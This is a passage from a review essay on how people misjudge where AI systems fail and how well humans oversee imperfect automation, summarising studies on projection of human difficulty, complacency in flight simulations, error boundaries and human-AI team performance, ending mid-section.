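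For most random pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one didn't change anyone's belief about how it would do on the other. Seeing a model answer a question about a sitcom, for example, tells people little about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and showed respondents more of those. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified the one that did 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first question had been answered correctly. People therefore generalize in consistent ways, which software can partly learn from the text of the questions.

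Mistakes changed people's beliefs more often than successes did. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, in line with the survey responses. If a model answered a basic question about colour correctly, people were unlikely to change their view of its ability in chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to make them doubt that ability. One respondent explained their change of belief by saying that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

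This asymmetry is not necessarily a bias, because someone who already expects a model to be right learns more from a mistake than from another success. The respondent's reasoning would also be sound if the model were a person, since people who get easy questions wrong rarely do well on hard ones.

### When the stronger model does worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the stronger one can do single-variable calculus as well as the other two.

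Suppose there are 10 questions of each kind. The user gives the weaker model 10 questions and gets 10 right answers, and gives the stronger model all 30 and gets 20 right answers. Vafa and colleagues compare the error rates, which are zero for the weaker model and 33% for the stronger one, but the stronger model also produces 10 more right answers. If a right answer gains the user *g* and an error loses the user *c*, the weaker model is worth 10*g* and the stronger one 20*g* − 10*c*. The stronger model is therefore worse only if an error does more harm than a right answer does good (*c* > *g*). That may not be true of suggested titles for a talk. For unchecked drug doses, *c* might be 100 times *g*, which would make the stronger model worth −980*g*.

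Vafa and colleagues also prove that this reversal is possible for any two models where the stronger gets everything right that the weaker does, as long as the stronger makes some mistake and the weaker gets something right. In their proof, a hypothetical user asks the stronger model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The proof does not show how common the reversal is.

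To find out how real models compare, they scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the person's belief that the answer will be right, the score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

The weight α sets how heavily wrong answers count relative to right ones. Vafa and colleagues divide the total score by the highest possible total to get a number between 0 and 1, which they call weighted generalized accuracy. Each α corresponds to a deployment threshold of α/(1 + α), the confidence at which a user with that α should start using the model. An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 gives 99%. The table shows four of the eight models they compared.

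| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Alpaca, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

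The evidence for that conclusion is thin. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, a range of 0.013, compared with 0.103 at 50%. Each score comes from a sample of 500 question pairs, and the researchers give no margins of error. The threshold at which GPT-4 falls behind also depends on the measure. On a second measure, based on cross-entropy, it was the best of the eight at 95% and the worst at 99%.

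Because the score is divided by the highest possible total, it also largely leaves out how many questions a model got wrong, which a cautious user would want to know. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average of 1 − *b* over the questions a model got wrong. Scores just under 0.4 mean that the average belief for those questions was a little over 60% for every model. A model that makes far fewer mistakes can still score slightly worse, even if its users suffer less damage overall.

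No survey respondent judged GPT-4 or Alpaca by name. The fitted BERT model predicted the beliefs behind these scores using only the text of the two questions and whether the first answer was right. The more often a language model answers the first question correctly, the higher the predicted confidence in its second answer, even when that answer is wrong. Under any such rule, a more able model will tend to be trusted more on the questions it still gets wrong. Real users would also see how an answer was worded, and most would see more than one answer.

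In some cases, the survey's respondents were misled. After seeing a correct answer to a question about household saving, they became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 (70B) got the arithmetic wrong. The same model correctly tracked which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, but failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording.

MIT's account of the research, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), reports that participants were good at predicting other people's answers and much worse at predicting a language model's. The comparison comes from a small additional test with 585 pairs of questions, all high-school chemistry or simple logic puzzles. Respondents knew that each answer came from either a person or an AI, but not which, so they had to apply the same rules to both. Their predictions were more accurate when the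 answers came from a person because people and the model made their mistakes in different places, at least on these two kinds of question.

### Expecting one general ability

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people distinguish between an AI's abilities in different subjects as much as they distinguish between a person's. Its 203 participants each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets on each of four topics: art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or "an AI system".

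The researchers matched the AI partners to the human ones for accuracy on each topic, so any difference in how participants rated the two came mostly from their beliefs about AI. Some pairs were strong and others weak, and the language models used were already modest by the standards of early 2023. Two-thirds of participants saw the real scores after each set, and the rest got no feedback.

Without feedback, participants expected an AI to outscore them by 3.0 points out of 12, but another person to outscore them by only 0.8. Feedback narrowed this gap quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. By the end, participants still rated the strong AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally strong people, and the weak ones about 0.2 points higher than equally weak people.

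Kelly and colleagues then analyzed how participants' estimates varied by topic using item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the difference between the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They applied it to each participant's estimates to infer the abilities the participant attributed to the partner. For both kinds of partner, a model with a separate ability for each topic fitted the estimates better than one with a single ability. So people noticed that an AI was better at some topics than others.

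However, participants expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, even though the true correlations were similar. For example, participants with a weak AI partner at first overestimated it overall but underestimated it in mathematics and video games. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates by a similar amount for all four topics, including the two they had already underestimated. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It leads people to trust an AI too much on its worst topics and too little on its best.

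By the final round, participants' estimates differed more between topics, but still not enough, particularly for the AI partners. Four sets per topic is limited evidence, so even a careful learner with a strong initial expectation might have kept it. The comparison with human partners is more informative because participants had the same amount of evidence about them.

### Mistaking what is hard for people for what is hard for an AI

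Even within one subject, people have to guess which problems will be difficult for an AI. *Human Learning about AI*, by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux of Harvard University, tests whether people base this guess on how difficult the problems are for humans, a habit the researchers call human projection.

The researchers collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured the human difficulty of each problem as the percentage of adults who got it wrong in an online test. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

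Another 911 participants then estimated ChatGPT's chances of solving individual problems, while 222 others estimated the chances of a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other, and neither was told anything about difficulty. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, the estimates fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 for ChatGPT, so participants projected human difficulty onto the AI about half as strongly as onto a person. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, although they should hardly have changed.

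The slope may be half-strength because participants thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics, rather than as only half human. Dreyfuss and Raux found nearly the same slope in the estimates for people made by the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people.

How hard a problem is for humans also affected what people learned from seeing ChatGPT's answer to it. Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to estimate how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem, showed them its result on another problem, and then asked for the estimate again. A success raised the estimate more if the other problem was hard, and a failure lowered it more if the other problem was easy. In their regression, a success on a problem 80 points harder raised the estimate by about 13 points more. The effect of difficulty was weaker after failures.

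These inferences make sense for human students, so exam designers rely on them. Solving a hard problem is good evidence that a student has ability, and failing an easy one is good evidence that the student lacks it. ChatGPT 3.5 failed easy and hard problems equally often, so a failure on an easy problem was no more informative than a failure on a hard one.

### Too much trust and too little from one habit

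Participants tended to overestimate ChatGPT on about half of the problems, the easier ones, and underestimate it on the rest. These errors nearly cancelled out, so their trust looks well calibrated on average. They gave ChatGPT a mean 80% chance of success, and it succeeded 82% of the time. A straight line through their estimates, 90 − 0.32 × difficulty, crosses 82% at a difficulty of 25, close to the median of 24.

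Suppose a reviewer with these beliefs accepts an answer unread if it seems at least 80% likely to be right, and checks it otherwise. The line reaches 80% at a difficulty of about 31, so the reviewer accepts ChatGPT's answers to problems easier than that and checks the rest. But ChatGPT is wrong about 18% of the time in both groups, so the reviewer finds no more errors than by checking the same number of answers at random. On the easier problems, the reviewer overrelies on ChatGPT and misses its mistakes. If the reviewer redoes the hard problems by hand instead of checking ChatGPT's answers, the result is underreliance, which is especially harmful here because most people get the hardest problems wrong.

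Fixing this requires a flatter line. A general warning to trust the AI less would instead lower the whole line, which would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

A newer model can change the direction of people's prediction errors even if their beliefs stay the same. If it got every one of these school problems right, the same predictions would be too low at every level of difficulty, so people who assume that AI struggles with what humans find hard would only underestimate it. If it also failed more often on other tasks that people find easy than on those they find hard, people would expect its success rate to fall with difficulty when it actually rises. Researchers therefore have to measure how well human difficulty predicts advanced models' errors for each kind of work.

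Underreliance may also have causes other than projection. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. An overconfident reviewer would redo an AI's work even if they knew exactly how reliable the AI was, so teaching them where it fails might not help much.

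### All or nothing

Projection also makes it hard to divide work sensibly between people and an AI. Suppose people do better than the AI at easy tasks and the AI does better at hard ones. A manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI believes that whoever is better at one kind of task must be more able, and so must be better at the other kind too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a manager ends up using the AI for both kinds of task or for neither.

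They tested a milder version of this prediction with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices between the AI and a person, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more problems from each set. Choosing people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would give an expected 14.4 successes out of 20, compared with 13.2 for choosing the AI every time and 10.1 for choosing people every time.

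Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half worked with an AI that the instructions called a black box and described without human terms. Participants in the Morgan group were more likely to use the AI for everything (34%, compared with 15% in the black-box group) and less likely to choose the best division of labour (55%, compared with 73%).

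Full projection cannot describe most of these people, since even in the Morgan group more than half chose the division that the theory rules out. The result for the best choice is also fragile, because it comes from 117 participants and only just reaches statistical significance. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box group was also less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

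### Why strange mistakes cost more trust

Outside mathematics, people seldom have a difficulty score, but they can still ask whether a person would have made the same mistake as the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a user's question with a stock of prepared questions and shows the human-vetted answer to the closest match, rather than writing its own. When it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

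The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of failed answers to the same question that parents rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. For example, when a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install the seat is useless but understandable, while an answer about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read three helpful conversations with the chatbot Dewey, followed by two failures. One group saw reasonable failures and the other saw strange ones. Participants' estimates of how often Dewey answers correctly fell 80% further after the strange failures, and their trust fell 75% further. At the end, they could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. In the group that saw reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared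 with 39% in the other group. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. These are only about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in link choices is more reliable.

Dreyfuss and Raux regard the extra loss of trust as a mistake, because Dewey's answers were mostly very useful and its odd failures came from measuring similarity differently than humans do. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food notices the error at once, but is more likely to overlook an answer that is only slightly wrong. If people lose the most trust over errors that are easy to spot, they may give up on a system whose errors do little harm while still trusting one whose errors are more plausible.

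### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

Many of the decisions people now delegate have no correct answer. Someone who lets an AI agent pick an investment or divide a budget has to predict what it will choose. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested such predictions in January 2025 for *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. They gave 300 people in the United States nine decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, with small real payments. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot (GPT-4o) would choose, on average, on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each accurate prediction.

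| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away out of 100, if the recipient gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number chosen when guessing two-thirds of the average guess | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

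In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On He and colleagues' scale, where 0 means the prediction equals the average human choice and 1 means it equals the AI's, the results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. These figures slightly overstate how close the predictions came to the AI's choices, because the scale ignores direction. In the bet with a 35% chance, participants expected the AI to risk a little more than they did themselves, and it risked far less, but the prediction still scores 0.15.

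Participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI. Those who gave away more tokens expected it to give away more, and those who took bigger risks expected it to take bigger risks too. For most decisions, a person whose choice was 10 tokens above average predicted that the AI's choice would be 3.5 to 5 tokens above the average prediction. Generous people also predicted more generosity in a decision they had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers.

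In September 2025, He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices instead of GPT-4o's. This group projected their own tastes about as strongly as the first group had, but their average predictions were much more accurate because people resemble each other more than GPT-4o resembled them.

When users rely on such predictions to decide whether to delegate, a better AI can do more harm. Suppose a user anticipates only a fifth of the AI's bias, the top of the measured range, and finds it too much trouble to look into each decision. The user can make a standard choice, with an expected loss of 1, or delegate, with a loss equal to the square of the AI's bias. If the bias is 5.1, the user perceives it as 1.02, expects a loss of 1.04 and doesn't delegate. If developers reduce the bias to 4.9, the user perceives it as 0.98, expects a loss of 0.96 and delegates, but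 the actual loss is 24.

The gap between GPT-4o's choices and people's own came partly from the experiment's set-up. The model had to answer without reasoning first and had no information about the user's tastes. An assistant with a record of someone's past decisions might match their choices much more closely. He et al. expect that people will still assume an AI shares their own tastes even after its average choices match people's. If two people with different tastes each expect the same AI to choose as they would, at least one of them will be wrong, however good the AI is.

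### Whether experience corrects the predictions

In MIT's account, Ashesh Rambachan suggests that people may become better at predicting language models by using them more. He and colleagues found little sign of this. Participants who used AI at least two days a week were no more accurate than the others, and neither were those who paid for a subscription. This is only a correlation, since frequent users may differ in other ways. But experience with chatbots also seems to be poor preparation for this test, because most people use them to write and look things up, and seldom see what choices a chatbot would make with someone else's money.

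The trivia players and the participants in the 60-choice experiment had better conditions for learning than most users have, because they got clear feedback after every set or choice and the researchers had already sorted the tasks into a few labelled groups. They learned, but many still misjudged where the AI was strong.

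## Laboratory studies of monitoring and advice-taking when reliability varies

Overseers often have to catch a system's failures while busy with other work. Psychologists studied this in flight simulations long before chatbots existed, and one of their best-known findings seems to suggest that uneven reliability improves oversight.

### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants did a steering task and managed the fuel by hand while software watched for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the software caught stayed constant for some participants and changed every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software were much worse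 than the others at spotting the malfunctions it missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a monitoring task given to 24 adults. Participants watched four meters with moving pointers. In each 10-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a pointer out of its usual range. When the software caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the software fixed it in four seconds. When the software missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and participants had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

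The software caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in a block (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). In the constant-reliability group, half of the people had software that stayed at the higher rate and half had software that stayed at the lower one. In the other group, the software alternated between the two rates. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both groups.

In the first block, detection rates did not differ significantly between the groups. After that, people with changing software caught more failures than people with steady software. Their detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with steady software stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. People who had used steady software then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than people who had used changing software. The groups had done about equally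 well when monitoring by hand before they used the software.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result, reasoning that people who repeatedly use a device that behaves consistently form a view of it early and stop questioning it, whereas changing reliability keeps them open-minded. Attention also mattered. In the 1993 paper's other experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability changed. In the main experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automated, so some of the apparent complacency may have been participants following instructions.

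These findings don't justify making automation less reliable. If software catches 72% of malfunctions on average and a person catches 80% of those it misses, together they catch about 94%. If the software consistently catches 87.5%, the person needs to catch only about 55% of those it misses to reach the same total.

### Changes over time and differences between tasks

People in the flight simulation could benefit from being more alert even if they didn't know where the software was weak. The failures all looked alike and occurred on the same four meters, so glancing at the meters more often was enough. A more alert reviewer of a language model still has to decide which of a hundred outputs to check.

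The changes were also fairly easy to notice, since failures went from two in one block to seven in the next, though the detection rates alone don't show whether participants noticed them. But differences in reliability between tasks can stay hidden even from someone looking for changes. Suppose a model is bad at 5% of the tasks a reviewer sends it, and the mix of tasks is the same every week. Its overall error rate is then the same every week, so to the reviewer it resembles the steady software, which failed at unpredictable moments but at a constant rate.

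The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the claim that uneven competence harms oversight, and may support it. This is an inference, because Parasuraman and colleagues did not test software that was good at monitoring one meter and bad at monitoring another.

Other experimenters told people where automation was weak. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, told participants how the automation's reliability depended on the context. When the automation's reliability was constant and high, these participants detected significantly more failures than people in earlier experiments who had no such information. They apparently divided their attention more efficiently because they understood the automation better. This comparison is weaker evidence than one between randomly assigned groups would be.

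Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, found less encouraging results with air traffic controllers. Their conflict-detection tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft left their flight plans. Controllers who knew this appropriately trusted the tool less in those situations, but their overall performance was no better. They reported more real conflicts but also more false ones, so they had become more inclined to report a conflict without getting better at telling real ones from false ones.

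### One bad aid among several good ones

Many systems have several automated parts, and one may be much worse than the others. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids were not equally reliable. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability instead of judging each separately, a strategy the researchers call system-wide trust.

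*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that a bad aid also affected people's view of the whole system when there were four gauges, in an experiment by Rice and Geels, and eight, in one by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark. With two gauges, this might be expected because the bad aid is half of the system. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes an eight-gauge experiment in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The bad aid made participants depend less on the perfect ones, and its false alarms had a larger effect than its missed failures, perhaps because false alarms are easier to notice.

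These researchers were mainly interested in good aids losing trust they deserved, but pooling also leads people to trust the bad aid too much. The eight aids were 96.25% reliable on average. Someone who applied that figure to all of them would underrate each perfect aid by less than 4 percentage points and overrate the bad one by more than 26. The more good parts a system has, the more its average overrates a bad one. Participants probably did not average the aids this exactly.

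Rice and colleagues also tested the effect in two online surveys. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and 120 people to imagine a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Compared with people who read the same story without the fault, respondents had less trust in the faulty device and in other devices, such as the autopilot. People who felt most negatively about failing automation lost the most trust, while age, gender and income made no clear difference.

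Rice and colleagues call system-wide trust a robust phenomenon, but the loss of trust varied significantly between devices, so respondents did not treat the plane or the car as a single unit. A passenger might also reasonably suspect that an airline with faulty masks neglects its other equipment. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, still consider it unresolved whether users tell automated subsystems apart. The trivia players studied by Kelly and colleagues distinguished an AI's abilities by topic, but not enough.

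People who trust one aid can also miss the failure of another. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants did a simulated air traffic task with a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced aid. They were worse at detecting a failure of the advanced aid when the highlighting also failed, which suggests that they relied on the highlighting to decide where to look.

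### Simple and complex error boundaries

How easily people learn where an AI fails depends on the pattern of its failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game in which crowd workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labeled each object as defective or not. Workers could accept the label, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only if the label was more than 80% likely to be right.

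Workers had no way to learn the random rule that determined whether an object was defective. They could learn only Marvin's error boundary, the line between the objects it got right and the ones it got wrong. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. By about round 45, the worker had worked out that colour was irrelevant, and made few mistakes after that.

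Workers earned more when the rule for Marvin's errors was simple, such as "red and square", than when it had two alternatives, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. With the number of features fixed, they did better when the rule was more specific.

The boundary was harder to learn when Marvin's errors were partly random. Workers still improved with practice when Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects inside the boundary and none outside it. But when it failed on 85% of objects inside and 15% outside, the share of workers choosing the better option stayed close to 50%.

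That last result may reflect the pay as much as learning. If Marvin never fails outside the boundary, accepting its answer there earns 4 cents. If it fails 15% of the time, accepting earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, only a little more than pressing "compute". A worker who understood the boundary perfectly might still choose to press "compute". Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers per condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, so ordinary users might well learn more slowly than the results suggest.

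*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a similar test in a simulated battle, where researchers had made AIs fail in specific situations. One AI stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. People who understood the flaw knew when to switch the AI off and could lure enemies out of that quadrant to keep it working. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but less predictable one.

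In related experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that updating an AI to be more accurate can hurt a team's performance if the AI makes new errors where users have learned to trust it. Suppose an old version of Marvin is wrong about 20 of 100 objects, all small circles. A worker who knows this overrides it on those and earns 4 cents on each of the other 80, or 320 cents. A new version is right about the small circles but wrong about 10 large squares. If the worker keeps overriding it on small circles and accepting the rest, earnings fall to 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents, although Marvin's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%.

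Seven years after the Marvin experiments, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

### Odd errors and unfamiliar cases

People may not mind an odd pattern of errors as long as they can see it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram. The researchers designed the auction so that participants did best by bidding what the chance was worth to them.

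Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the observed rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, so actual bids fell by 6 cents rather than 20. In Lee and See's terms, this is low resolution. The comparison is rough because participants wrote their own prompts and had to allow for their own mistakes in writing them.

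Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected the easy errors to put people off more, as strange failures did in the experiment with the parenting chatbot. People's general expectations of AI, measured by questionnaires before and after the task, did fall slightly more after easy errors.

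The researchers suggest that reliance depends partly on how clearly a person sees where the tool fails. The diagrams came roughly in order of difficulty, so a run of failures on the simple ones was as easy to spot as a run on the complex ones. Chatbot users seldom see mistakes sorted by the difficulty of the task.

According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) studied people working with an AI on three difficult tasks. On cases unlike those the AI was trained on, they did no better than the AI alone, even though people might be expected to help most where the AI is likely to be weak. An AI's weakness on unfamiliar cases is evidently not enough, by itself, to make human help valuable.

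### Why people miss rare errors

In simulations of this kind, people have tended to catch a smaller share of failures when automation is more reliable. Bagheri and Jamieson treat poor detection under constant, highly reliable automation as already established. But the original flight simulation did not show this effect. Among people whose software had constant reliability, those whose software failed seven times per block were no better at catching failures than those whose software failed twice. With only about six people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

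Very rare errors are also hard to study. If the software in that simulation had been 99% reliable, each participant would have faced about two failures in two hours, too few to measure anyone's detection rate.

The effect arises partly because people stop looking, but rare errors are easier to miss even for someone who examines every output with the same care. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of such judgements, represents a reviewer's suspicion of an output as a number. This number is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for right outputs and *d*′ for wrong ones, so a larger *d*′ means the reviewer can better tell them apart. The reviewer rejects an output if the suspicion exceeds a threshold.

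If a share *p* of outputs is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the threshold that minimises mistakes is

*d*′/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*′.

The table shows what happens to a reviewer with *d*′ = 2 who always uses the best threshold.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |

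This reviewer distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones equally well in every row. At a 1% error rate, even a fairly suspicious output is probably right, so accepting it avoids more mistakes than it causes. But if a missed error does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the best threshold at the same error rate accepts only 16% of wrong outputs and also rejects 16% of right ones.

A single threshold works poorly when an AI's competence is uneven. If the same reviewer uses the threshold suited to a 1% error rate on a kind of task where the AI is wrong half the time, they accept 90% of its errors on that task, compared with 16% at the right threshold.

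### People and AI against the better of the two

People can make better judgements with an aid and still miss most of the benefit it could give them. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% reliable aids improved discrimination, but other recent studies had found that people using such aids fall well short of the best performance possible with them.

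Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same gap in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers combined 370 differences, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval for the shortfall: 0.07 to 0.39).

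The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. The last column below is a rough ceiling that assumes people and the AI make mistakes independently.

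| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Always picking whichever is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, people made the final decision. In that arrangement, the human-AI team beats the AI alone only if people correct more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as the AI improves. If a reviewer corrects half the errors of an AI that is 73% accurate, the reviewer can wrongly overturn up to 18% of its right answers before the team does worse than the AI alone. If the AI is 95% accurate, the limit is 2.6%.

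The average loss also varied by type of task, and was 0.27 for decisions among fixed options, which made up about 85% of the results. For tasks such as writing or making images, the combination did better than either alone by 0.19, but with only 34 results this could be chance. *Confirmation bias* notes that the overall loss disappears if the analysis includes only experiments from 2022 and 2023.

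*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis of generative AI, found the loss again. It used AI agents to find and read the literature, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 results inform the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The confidence interval for that gap, from 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps with the earlier one, so there is no good evidence that the gap has grown.

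Teams did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea that teams benefit from knowing who is good at what, but the researchers warn that such associations don't establish causes. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' errors. The pipeline also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the newest models are probably underrepresented.

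Neither analysis directly measures the harm from uneven competence. "The better of the two" means better on average over a whole experiment, and a manager may not know in advance which that will be. Still, if people could reliably tell which of an AI's answers to accept, they would not worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them.

### Students, crowd workers and trained overseers

Many of these experiments tested students or crowd workers who had used the system for an hour or two. Such studies are good at isolating causes. Bansal and colleagues, for example, could change Marvin's error boundary while keeping everything else the same. They also knew exactly which answers were wrong, whereas a hospital or law firm has no complete list of the errors its reviewers missed.

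Effect sizes are harder to generalize from the lab to trained overseers. In the 2026 analysis, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, though in the 2024 analysis the type of participant made no significant difference to whether a human-AI team beat the better of the human or the AI alone. Trained overseers usually know more about the subject, and the 2024 results suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task use it better. Trained overseers may also care more about the outcome than a participant who stands to lose 16 cents.

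But training doesn't guarantee discrimination, as the air traffic controllers showed, and long experience with a reliable system could make complacency worse. Marvin's users also got immediate feedback, which professionals may not get. Participants in the flight simulation had ten minutes of practice and fell behind within about 20 minutes. We can't tell from this whether a pilot with ten years' experience would stay alert for longer or would have stopped monitoring years ago.

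## Trials with consultants, recruiters, developers and doctors

In several randomised trials, professionals did work much like their own, some with AI and some without. Most of the trials used invented or reconstructed cases, because the researchers had to know the right answer, but the participants had real training and often a bonus or their reputation at stake. Most of the AI systems tested date from 2023 to 2025, so the trials are better evidence of how professionals use AI than of what AI can now do.

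### Consultants launching a shoe

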